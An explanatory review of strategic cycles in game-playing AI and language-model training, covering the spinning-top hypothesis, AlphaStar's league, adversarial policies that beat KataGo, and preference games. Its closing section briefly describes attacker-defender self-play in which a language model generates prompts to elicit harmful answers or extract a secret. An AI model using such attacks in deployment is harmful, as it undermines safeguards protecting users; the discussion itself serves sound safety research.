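They also prove that many real games contain extremely long cycles. The proof uses agents that signal their identity through their moves. Call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. Then for any table of wins, draws and losses among 2^n agents (rounded down), there are strategies that produce exactly that table:

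1. Give each strategy a number, and have it begin by sending that number in code.
2. Each player decodes the opponent's number and looks up their result in the table.
3. The two players cooperate to bring that result about.

In tic-tac-toe, each player can send the other 5.58 bits of information through its moves while the result is still open. This is enough that, for any 47-by-47 payoff table, some set of strategies produces it. In Go, the players can leave the centre of the board empty and each fill one half. Each player can place its 180 stones in 180! different orders, which is enough to send about 1,094 bits. After 360 moves, Black resigns if the payoff table lists a loss for Black, and otherwise plays in the centre and wins. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next. In a ten-minute game of StarCraft, Dota or Quake, a player who takes 60 actions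 a second and sends one bit per action can send 36,000 bits.

The theorem gives only lower bounds on the size of the payoff table. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players have no time to signal, so the theorem guarantees only a table with a single agent, even though the game has a cycle of length three.

The theorem shows that such strategies exist, but it gives no reason to expect training to find them. To take part in the cycle in Go, Black must recognise a code and then resign when one more move would win the game. Training that rewards winning discourages such resignations. The theorem also does not establish how common such strategies are, since the same construction can produce a perfect ranking as easily as a cycle.

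It also does not place the cycles at any particular level of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues expect the signalling strategies to be weak, and those that fill half a Go board surely are. But a strong program could conceivably signal with a few reasonable opening moves, resign to other signalling programs that send certain codes, and play its best against everyone else.

The abstract of "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" overstates the theorem by describing it as proof of the spinning-top geometry. The theorem proves only that long cycles exist, and the paper later says that the shape itself needs to be tested empirically.

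One of their calculations does address skill directly. They apply the lower bound on the length of the longest cycle to tic-tac-toe players that search a fixed number of moves ahead, and find that the bound falls rapidly as the search gets deeper. The calculation covers all such players rather than a sample, but a smaller lower bound doesn't prove that the longest cycle is shorter.

### Tables of search programs

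Tic-tac-toe has up to 10^567 deterministic strategies that behave differently, so nobody can write down its full table. Czarnecki and colleagues instead built 2,000 agents per game. Of these, 950 searched a fixed number of moves ahead and tried to win, 900 did the same search but tried to lose, and 150 used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating games. Each agent design had 50 versions with different random seeds, which determined the agents' arbitrary choices. Every pair of agents played twice, swapping who went first. The researchers then removed agents with identical results, which left an average of about 1,000 per game.

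Eight of the payoff tables came from board games: two small versions of Go, two of Quoridor, a small version of Hex, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and a version of tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses. In all eight, the clusters were largest at intermediate strength and smaller at both ends. A ninth table, from StarCraft II, had the same pattern.

Several other games did not show this pattern. In a version of Blotto with 10 units and 5 fields, the clusters kept growing towards the top. Rearranging a good allocation gives an equally good one, so a strong player has to mix many of them. Kuhn poker looked similar to Blotto. In the disc game, 1,000 random points surround the centre, so the equilibrium can use all of them and they form a single cluster.

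Czarnecki and colleagues interpret this as a contrast between games made for people to play and games made for study. Hidden information would explain it at least as well. In the eight board games, both players see everything and take turns. Such games always have a deterministic strategy that can't be beaten over a pair of games with the seats swapped, so the best players don't need to randomise. In Blotto and Kuhn poker, players can't see the opponent's choice or card, and strong players must randomise. StarCraft II is the only one of the nine real games with hidden information, and its payoff table has other problems.

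### Learning curves and the pessimistic oracle

The same tables can show how large a population must be to escape cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated a simple learner that starts with a population of the k weakest agents. At each step, it replaces the oldest member with an agent from the table that beats the population on average.

Usually several agents qualify, and the learner's pessimistic oracle returns the one with the worst average results. An oracle that returned the strongest would often jump straight to the top of the table and miss the cycles lower down. The pessimistic choice is closer to training by gradients or reinforcement learning, which tends to find a small improvement first.

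The five agents from the clustering example show the effect. With a population of one, the learner starts with the agent that resigns and moves to, say, rock. Both paper and the fourth option beat rock, but paper is weaker on average, so the oracle returns paper, then scissors, then rock again, and the learner never reaches the fourth option. With a population of two and no duplicates, the learner soon holds two of the three throws, such as rock and paper. Scissors only breaks even against that pair, so only the fourth option beats it.

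The measured games behaved similarly. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Larger ones became stronger before getting stuck, and above a critical population size the learner reached the best agents in almost every experiment. No population was large enough in the disc game, and a single agent was enough in a game that follows the Elo model.

A related theorem gives part of the reason. If the population contains a whole Nash cluster, any new agent that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster. The experiments require a new agent only to beat the population on average, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They also involve no training, because the oracle picks from a list of about 1,000 finished agents. The critical sizes therefore apply only to these tables, since a different sample of agents would have different clusters and could need a larger or smaller population.

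### How the sample shapes the top

The spinning-top shape comes partly from how the agents were made. The narrow bottom depends on the 900 agents that try to lose, which the researchers included to make sure they would find it. The narrow top depends partly on removing duplicates. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so an agent that searches nine moves ahead always reaches the end of the game and never needs its random seed. All 50 versions of this agent therefore play identically, and only one remains in the table.

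The seeds may also account for many of the cycles in the middle. Two agents that play at random are equally skilled, but because their seeds are fixed, replaying their two games always gives the same results, so one agent may beat the other every time. If results between such agents were like independent coin flips with no ties, a quarter of all groups of three would form a cycle. Averaging over the seeds would merge the agents into a single random player and remove these cycles. Deeper search leaves less to chance, so the effect would shrink towards the top.

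The cycles are still real, since a learner can exploit the habits of a deterministic opponent, and Czarnecki and colleagues point out that trained networks tend to become almost deterministic. But the shape is less informative about styles of play, because what look like styles may be chance results that repeat only because the players are deterministic.

Their supplement contains an even simpler way to produce a spinning top. Give every agent a rating S drawn from a bell curve, and set

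payoff(i, j) = S_i − S_j + ½(W_ij − W_ji),

where each W is independent random noise. In their simulation, the ratings and the noise have the same variance, so noise makes up about 20% of the mean squared payoff. It is just as large between two strong agents as between two average ones, yet the largest clusters are in the middle because that is where most of the agents are. When they instead spread the ratings evenly and added noise to an Elo game, the result did not look like a top. A wide middle can therefore reflect how many agents the sample contains at each level, even if skill does nothing to reduce cycling.

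Counting cycles of length three has a similar problem. Every such cycle through an agent includes one opponent it beats and one it loses to. Among 101 agents with no ties, an agent that beats 50 others can belong to at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 cycles. One that beats 90 can belong to at most 90 × 10 = 900, and one that beats everyone can't belong to any. So in any game, a plot of cycles against win rate has to narrow at both ends.

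Czarnecki and colleagues avoided sampling in one game they designed, the Parity Game of Skill. Players take turns to flip a visible bit, leave it alone or end the game by naming its value. A version with three turns per player has only 161 deterministic strategies, and the complete payoff table has the shape, with clusters of up to 40 agents. This proves that a whole game can have the shape, but not that Go or chess does.

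The StarCraft II table requires the most caution. It contains 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, and none of them tries to lose. Even so, the bottom is narrow, because AlphaStar's later agents trained to beat the earlier ones, and the earlier ones never learned to defend against them. Czarnecki and colleagues say in the supplement that the table describes the geometry of AlphaStar's training and not necessarily that of StarCraft II. They would expect a cone with a wide base if weak agents were sampled more evenly.

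Bertrand and colleagues later split several of these tables into disc games. In the tables for Go and AlphaStar, the largest component had no cycles. This is compatible with a spinning-top shape, since a game can have a clear overall ranking and still contain many cycles among strategies of intermediate strength.

The strong agents in the board games are also built alike, and Cebra and Strang found that similar agents tend to look ranked. This similarity may therefore explain some of the narrowing, independently of strength.

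### Games between people

Data from human players avoid the artificial seeds, but most pairs of players never play each other. Bertrand and colleagues used 4.7 million chess games played on Lichess between August 2019 and May 2020 by more than 40,000 strong players, who form about 800 million possible pairs. They also used 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games among 20,000 players.

To reduce noise, Balduzzi and colleagues kept only pairs of players that had met many times. For chess pairs that had met more than 80 times, the largest component of the decomposition was cycle-free. It was nearly cycle-free with a threshold of 60 or 70 meetings. For StarCraft II, the largest component was less clearly cycle-free, even with a threshold of 200.

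The filter removes noise, but also evidence of cycles. At most about 59,000 of the 800 million chess pairs can have met 80 times, and at most 8,500 StarCraft pairs can have met 200 times. A cycle of three players is visible only if all three pairs pass the filter. If the remaining matches connect any two players by only one chain, ratings can fit any results perfectly. A stricter filter could therefore make a game look more transitive just by leaving more gaps in the table.

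The chess data also come only from games between players rated at least 2200 and opponents rated at least 2400. An absence of cycles among them fits the spinning-top hypothesis, but the data include no average players for comparison. In the StarCraft data, the researchers combined each player's games across the three races (factions with different units), which would partly hide any cycle among the races.

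*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) examsined the whole range of skill in Xiangqi (Chinese chess). The researchers collected over 10,000 records from the gaming site PlayOK, grouped the players into bands by Elo rating and treated each band as one player. The Nash clusters were largest, and the three-band cycles most numerous, in the middle of the skill range.

This method could produce a spinning top even if the games don't have that shape. When two bands had no games against each other, the researchers filled in the result that Elo ratings predict, and those predictions contain no cycles. Very strong and very weak players are usually rare, so the gaps are likely to be most common at the ends of the scale, and filling them this way would make the ends appear to have fewer cycles. Hamilton and colleagues warn that assuming transitivity when measuring intransitivity is circular.

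The formula for filling the gaps also wrongly uses half the width of each band instead of its midpoint, so two bands of equal width would always tie, however far apart they are. This is presumably a misprint, but if the program used the same formula, the filled-in results would be wrong.

Treating bands as players also averages over everyone in a band, which removes most of the differences in style that are supposed to cause the cycles. The remaining comparisons are between neighbouring bands whose true results are close to even, so luck can easily reverse the measured results.

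*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2022) draws on far more data, over one billion games from Lichess and another chess server, FICS. It also uses Nash clustering and counts of three-way cycles, and reports a spinning top. The method builds its payoff table from a sample of the games, so the noise in the result depends on the number of games behind each entry rather than the size of the archive. The count of cycles would also narrow at both ends for the arithmetical reason given above.

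### Cycles produced by chance

If three players follow the Elo model exactly, there is no cycle among them, but a researcher who counts wins to decide who beats whom may still find one. The table gives the probability of this, assuming no draws.

| Games per pair | Equal players | Neighbours 10 rating points apart | Neighbours 50 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| 11 | 25% | 25% | 16% |
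| 101 | 25% | 21% | 0.7% |
| 1,001 | 25% | 5% | about 0% |

Playing more games reduces the number of false cycles only if the players differ in strength. Among 100 equal players, chance produces about 40,000 apparent cycles of length three, no matter how many games they play. Noise is therefore most misleading where many players have similar ratings, which in most populations is the middle, and this creates the same pattern that the hypothesis predicts.

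The Xiangqi data are sparse by this standard. With 30 rating bands, 10,000 games would average only about 23 per pair of bands. Noise might therefore explain any cycles in these data, but it can't explain those in the board-game tables, because those agents are deterministic and two games determine the result of each pairing exactly.

Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three versions of a Xiangqi program, labelled black, red and blue, which were trained by self-play with DeepMind's AlphaZero method. Black beat red with probability 0.62, red beat blue with probability 0.54, and blue presumably beat black with probability 0.63. The paper gives the last result as red beating black, which contradicts the first. Each pair played at least 100 games.

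Red's win over blue is the least certain of the three results. If two players were evenly matched, a given side would score at least 54 out of 100 about 24% of the time, so blue may be better than red, in which case there is no cycle. The evidence that the payoffs have a cyclic part, which a simple rating model can't capture, is much stronger. If blue beats black 63% of the time and black beats red 62% of the time, additive log-odds imply that blue should beat red about 74% of the time, but it won only 46%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, unless the researchers picked these three versions from a large number.

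Hamilton and colleagues studied the sampling problem by simulation. Their measure of intransitivity is

(1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the rating part),

calculated from log-odds. A value above 1 means that the cyclic part is larger. They simulated three players with known strategies for rock-paper-scissors and compared the measured value with the true one. A rough indication appeared early, but close agreement took more than 1,000 games per pair, and the more cyclic cases needed more games than the others. Few pairs of human players ever meet that often.

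### Preferences between language models

Payoff tables can also record which of two language models people prefer. Ma and colleagues build a symmetric game from such preferences, where the payoff is the probability that a judge prefers model j to model k, minus the probability that the judge prefers k to j.

Cycles can arise here even if every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three models, from best to worst, as A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The combined table is rock-paper-scissors with wins worth 1/3. Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785.

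Such a cycle comes from disagreement among the judges, so changing the judges can remove it without changing any model. In a game like chess, a cycle can arise because one player's strategy counters another's, but here the models don't interact.

Ma and colleagues tested whether allowing for cycles helps choose the best model for a given prompt. They used ten language models and 8,742 prompts from RouterBench, a benchmark for deciding which model should answer a prompt. They sampled preferences from three judges, each with a consistent ranking. They also tested five agents that drive a simulated car. The table shows the average exploitability of the choices, so lower is better.

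| Method | Uses the prompt or situation | Allows cycles | Language models | Driving agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single equilibrium for all cases | no | yes | 0.423 | 0.105 |
| Ratings for each case | yes | no | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| Equilibrium for each case | yes | yes | 0.380 | 0.066 |

For the language models, taking the prompt into account helped more than allowing for cycles. Without its correction for missing feedback, the third method scored 0.398, no better than the ratings. For the driving agents, allowing for cycles made the larger difference.

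In head-to-head comparisons on the language models, the judges slightly preferred a basic rating model's choices to the equilibrium method's, by 0.014. Ma and colleagues write that their method won all of these comparisons, so either that statement or the sign in their table is wrong.

The benefit of allowing for cycles also depends on how much the judges disagree. In a simulation, the equilibrium method did about as well as the corrected ratings with one judge, whose preferences had no cycles, and better with three or five judges. However, exploitability scores don't measure how often the preferences form cycles.

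## Reports from large training runs

A payoff table of finished agents can reveal cycles among them, but not whether those cycles slowed training. Reports from large training runs are more useful for this question, but they need careful reading because designers usually run such a system once and then explain why it worked. An ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system and measures what changes, is much better evidence than the designers' explanation.

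In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. They argue that self-play learns quickly but may cycle forever, citing the 2019 analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues. To address this, they trained AlphaStar in a league of agents.

### AlphaStar's league

The league is a growing population with three kinds of learning agent. The agents all start as copies of a network that imitates human games, and they regularly add frozen copies of themselves to the league.

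- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, are the ones meant to play well. They spend 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past members of the league. The other 15% go to past main exploiters and to old main agents that they can no longer beat.
- Three main exploiters train only against the main agents. An exploiter adds a copy of itself when it beats all three in more than 70% of games, or when its time runs out. It then starts again from the imitation network.
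- Six league exploiters train against the whole league, looking for weaknesses that all its members share. After adding a copy, they start again with probability 25%.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article for general readers, explains why the league includes exploiters. If every agent is trained only to win as often as possible, none is rewarded for specialising in exposing the main agents' flaws. Exploiters are trained to expose those flaws, so they can be useful even if they lose to most of the league.

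Main agents and league exploiters choose past opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play. Ordinary fictitious self-play gives every past opponent equal weight, which wastes games on opponents the agent always beats. The prioritised version picks opponent B from a set of candidates with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]),

where A is the learning agent and the sum runs over all the candidates. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the agent's own level. With three past opponents and p = 2, the shares are:

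| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal weights | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The default weighting trains agents on their weaknesses, whereas rectified Nash response, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed at the same laboratory in the same year, trains them on their strengths. The largest system whose report cites the 2019 analysis therefore adopted its diagnosis but did not use the algorithm that Balduzzi and colleagues preferred.

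Prioritised sampling doesn't prevent cycles by itself. Suppose the league contains rock, paper and scissors, and the learner can make only one fixed throw. With p = 2, a learner that plays rock meets paper 80% of the time and rock 20%, so its best response is scissors. From scissors it moves to paper, and from paper back to rock. An AlphaStar agent is less limited, because it can randomise and change its plans when it sees the opponent's units.

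### Removing parts of the league

The ablations used a smaller setup, with one map, one race and ten billion training steps. The first set compared ways of choosing opponents, using main agents only:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equal weights | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1273 | 70% |
| Current version (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
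| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play produced much stronger agents than either method that used only past versions. It came within 21 Elo points of the mixture, and by the paper's Elo formula a 21-point lead means winning 51% of games. These results therefore show little sign that self-play failed to make progress.

The agent did forget more. The last column gives its win rate against the past version it did worst against, averaged over training. But 46% is a narrow loss, whereas a learner cycling through rock, paper and scissors would score 0% on this measure. The test could also have missed long cycles. If the main agents added copies on the same schedule as in the full league, one every two billion steps, each run produced only about five past versions.

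The second set of ablations added the exploiters:

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

This is the best evidence from any large run that a population with specialised roles helps. The gain of 284 points means that the full league's main agents should beat those trained without exploiters in 67% of games by the paper's Elo formula, or 76% by the approximation printed next to it. (The two formulas don't agree.)

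Some of the gain may come from the way Vinyals and colleagues measured it. The test opponents were 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies, 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters. Only the full league trains against league exploiters, which made up about a third of the test opponents. A league with exploiters also trains more agents, so it uses more computation unless each agent gets less.

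The last column is harder to interpret. The caption presents relative population performance as a measure of exploitability, but that measure covers only opponents from the two populations being compared, and the caption doesn't name the second population.

Human data mattered more than any choice of opponents. Without it, the agent's rating was 149. Starting from the imitation network raised the rating to 1020, and adding a penalty for straying from human play and rewards for following human build orders raised it to 1540. The league therefore worked with strategies that people had already found, and the ablations don't show whether it could have discovered a comparable variety by itself.

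The league also seems to depend on scale. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to follow AlphaStar's method with one main agent and four exploiters, generating games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learning from them at 1/30. The team concluded that a faithful copy could not succeed with so little computation. They added new kinds of exploiter and hand-written rules to reach the level of expert human players.

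The full version of AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. It played under an anonymous account, and its opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these matches don't directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play.

### Cycles that the league made

Vinyals and colleagues also counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league's payoff table, including only those in which each agent beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found around 3,000,000 that involve at least one exploiter and around 200 that involve only main agents.

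The caption with these figures accompanies a picture of a single race, but the cycle count must cover all three races. The league had almost 900 players, or about 300 per race, and 300 players can form at most 1.1 million cycles of length three, fewer than the caption reports.

The raw comparison exaggerates the difference, because far more groups of three include an exploiter than don't. The copying schedule suggests that nearly 300 of the 900 players were main agents. On that estimate, about 2.6% of the groups with an exploiter form a cycle, compared with about 0.005% of the groups without one. This reduces the ratio from 15,000 to about 500, which is still very large.

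This is direct evidence that StarCraft has many strategic cycles between trained agents, but it doesn't show how common cycles are in the game at large. An exploiter learns to beat particular opponents and can lose to everyone else without penalty, which makes cycles likely. The main agents are successive versions of three learners, and Cebra and Strang's results suggest that similar agents would look ranked anyway. The main agents also trained against opponents they had trouble with, so the lack of cycles among them may be a success of the league, and the table isn't enough to separate these explanations.

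### AlphaZero and OpenAI Five

Two other famous systems did not use exploiters. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero on games in which the latest network played both sides. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses. In Go, it beat AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, by 60 games to 40.

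AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network with a new one only if the new one won 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test. The test guards against a bad update but not against a cycle, since in rock-paper-scissors, paper would pass it against rock, scissors against paper, and rock against scissors.

Two features of AlphaZero make cycling less of a threat. First, chess, shogi and Go have no hidden information, so the best players don't need to randomise. Second, the network learns to imitate a tree search, which examines possible moves and replies in each position, rather than simply learning whatever beats its current version. A move that works only against a careless reply tends to look worse once the search finds a better reply.

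Silver and colleagues showed that self-play with search can produce very strong players in games whose full payoff tables contain enormous cycles. They didn't train a population for comparison, so their results leave open whether one would have helped.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, by having it play its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in 20%. The games against older versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent that needs only a few tricks to beat its latest version forgets how to play against anyone else. As in AlphaStar, the agent more often played past versions that it still had trouble beating.

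This explanation comes from the system's designers, Berner and colleagues, who say they chose many details for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, without full ablations. The run took ten months, and nobody repeated it without the 20% of games against past versions.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, and OpenAI then let the public play it for four days to look for weaknesses. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. The public games were a better test than one match against champions because thousands of teams could try unusual strategies, but four days of human play is still a limited search for the best response.

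### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Researchers have searched more thoroughly for weaknesses in Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman program that learned by self-play. The attacking programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They were not good at Go in general, and a human amateur could beat them.

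These results form a strategic cycle in which KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. If the first two results are certain and the third happens 97% of the time, the equilibrium of these three players gives each about a third of the weight. Nash clustering would then put the amateur in the same cluster as KataGo.

This cycle seems to conflict with the spinning-top hypothesis, according to which cycles become rarer among strong players. One possible reply is that the attacker isn't strong, so the cycle isn't among strong players. But in that case, having few cycles among strong players doesn't mean that those players are hard to exploit. Ratings summarise an agent's results against the opponents it has played, while exploitability depends on whichever possible opponent does best against it, so success against peers puts no limit on how exploitable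 an agent can be.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against adversarial attacks. One trained KataGo on positions built to resemble the known attack, another alternated between training new attackers and training the defender against them, and the third used a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

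The alternating defence is close to the idea behind PSRO and AlphaStar's exploiters. Its failure shows that a moderate number of rounds with real networks can leave a superhuman agent easy to exploit. This is consistent with the convergence theorems, which allow as many rounds as the game has strategies.

### Does going round a cycle count as novelty?

Research on open-ended learning uses cycles in three ways that are hard to reconcile. AlphaStar's designers treat them as an obstacle. So does *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025), which gives rock-paper-scissors dynamics as one reason self-play often fails to converge when actions are continuous, as in simulated racing. Perez Nieves and colleagues use cycles to argue for diversity. The third use is the hope that competition will keep producing new challenges, a hope Leibo and colleagues share with reservations.

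Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition precise enough to test this hope. They imagine an observer who watches a system's products and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

- Novel means that, for an observer who stops watching at some point, prediction errors keep reaching new highs further into the future.
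- Learnable means that watching for longer reduces the errors.

A learner that keeps cycling through rock, paper and scissors fails the test. After one cycle, an observer who has noticed the pattern predicts every move correctly, so they are never surprised and learn nothing more.

The disc game is a stranger case. If the disc has no edge, each lap of gradient self-play is bigger than the one before. Suppose an observer expects every future lap to repeat the last one they saw. Their predictions are worse for later laps and improve when they watch another lap, so the spiral is open-ended for them, although the agents only become more exploitable. An observer who has worked out the rule for the spiral can predict every agent exactly, so nothing is novel to them. Hughes and colleagues accept that open-endedness depends on the observer, but the example shows that their definition doesn't require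 the agents to improve.

Another test from the 2019 analysis is whether new agents enlarge the gamescape. In rock-paper-scissors, the gamescape stops growing after three agents. On the rim of a disc, self-play with a step size of 0.1 never lands exactly on an old position, so every agent adds a corner and the gamescape never stops growing. However, the first lap already covers 99.8% of the disc's area, so all later laps together can add only 0.2%.

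A cycle can provide new opponents for one pass through it, but almost none after that. To keep providing them indefinitely, a game would need new cycles to keep appearing, for example because agents discover strategies that change which older ones are useful. StarCraft and Go may be such games, but the cyclic part of a payoff table isn't enough to show that.

### Preferences as a game

Researchers can also train language models with the preference game from the previous section, in which a judge compares two models' answers. Swapping the models reverses the sign of the payoff only if the judge applies the same standard to both answers. If the judge tends to favour whichever answer comes first, showing the pair in both orders and averaging the results restores the symmetry, as playing one game with each colour does in chess.

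The usual method of training on preferences fits a reward to each answer so that the difference between two rewards predicts the log-odds of a preference. This is the Elo model applied to answers, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) instead train a model to predict the preference between two answers directly. They then look for the Nash equilibrium of the resulting game, a language model whose answers are predicted to be preferred at least half the time against any other model's.

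The two approaches can disagree even when there are no cycles. The three-player example in which Elo ranks the wrong player first shows this if the players are answers and the win rates are judges' preferences. A reward fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks answer 2 first, but the equilibrium is answer 1, which wins both its comparisons.

Munos and colleagues also penalise each model for moving away from a reference model. The penalty has the form −Ω(v) + Ω(w), as in the work of Ma and colleagues. It lets the last model converge, so there is no need to average over training. The training opponent is a blend of the current model and the reference. They tested the method on summarising text. They argue for using a game partly because of cycles in human preferences, but better summaries wouldn't show that such cycles are common, since the equilibrium can also help without them.

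### Self-play between language models

Several recent projects have language models play games against themselves to improve their reasoning. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three text games and kind of self-play as Liu and colleagues, but changes the reward. A second language model, GPT-4, scores the reasoning in each game. The method multiplies the usual learning signal from the game's result by the score for abstract, reusable reasoning, and adds a smaller bonus for reasoning that develops from turn to turn.

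With a four-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 10% to 20%, and on the 2023 AMC from 50% to 60%. In the same tests, the method of Liu and colleagues scored 45% on the AMC, below the untrained model. Both competitions are small samples. AIME has 30 questions, so the model went from three correct answers to six. The score on MATH500, which has 500 questions, was 76%, about five points above the method of Liu and colleagues.

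With the new reward, training is also no longer zero-sum, because both players can earn the bonus in the same game and GPT-4 may scale a win and a loss differently. The theorems about antisymmetric payoffs therefore don't apply directly, even though the games themselves are zero-sum.

In GameSmith, Li and colleagues increased the number of games instead. A language model wrote 26 new ones, and a second model programmed each game independently from its description to check that the two versions agreed. Training had two stages. The model first imitated a larger model's games against itself, then improved by its own self-play. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks:

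| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, and self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. The self-play stage is sensitive to the learning algorithm. With the method that Liu and colleagues use to correct for unequal seats, the scores of two of the four models fell slightly.

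A greater variety of games did help. With the amount of imitation data held fixed, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the smallest model's average from 59.1 to 63.5. This result doesn't show whether a variety of opponents would help within one game.

None of these three projects tests the claims about cycles. In each, one current model plays both sides, and the main comparisons are with other training data, other rewards or other ways of learning from the results. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against fixed opponents, but not with training against a growing population. The benchmarks measure reasoning outside the games, so a model could cycle through the same strategies at Kuhn poker while its mathematics improved.

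Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, had language models write the code for competing agents. The simplest version keeps improving one policy for each side, while another builds a large collection of policies that are both good and different from one another. In a car-chasing game, both versions produced policies better than strong human-designed ones, and the collection provided more variety. The researchers say they wanted a collection because self-play settles into one decent style of play, which can happen without any cycles.

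Kumar and colleagues measured cycling in *Digital Red Queen*. Besides experiments with a single fixed opponent, they ran a version in which each new Core War program had to beat its predecessors. Rock-paper-scissors cycles were less common when new programs had to compete against more predecessors. Over many rounds, the programs also did better against human-written programs they had not faced before. These results support training against past versions, at least in one small game.

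The same experiment is evidence against the hope of endless novelty. Programs from separate runs behaved more alike as the rounds went on. Changing opponents pushed evolution towards one general style of play.

### Attackers and defenders

Self-play for safety training fits the symmetric model less well. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) has one model alternate between writing prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and answering such prompts safely. The defender was more robust than one trained against a fixed set of attacks, and the attacks were more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. *Foundation Model Self-Play* includes a similar contest, in which programs learn to extract a secret from a language model and then to repair its defences.

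Letting each model play both roles and averaging the payoffs makes this contest symmetric, but the average hides how well each model defends, which is the result that matters. Suppose v's attacks succeed against w 70% of the time, and w's attacks succeed against v 60% of the time. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as −1, the symmetrised payoff to v is ½(0.4 − 0.2) = 0.1. Model v beats w even though its defence fails against most of w's attacks. It could raise its payoff further by improving only its attacks, which would make it no safer to use.

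The contest isn't quite zero-sum either. A defender that refuses every request can't lose to any attacker, but it is useless, so designers also have to reward helpful answers to harmless requests, and that reward doesn't come at the attacker's expense. For safety training it makes more sense to keep the two roles apart and measure the defender's exploitability against attackers trained to beat it. The Go results are a reason not to rely on the attackers used in training for this measurement.
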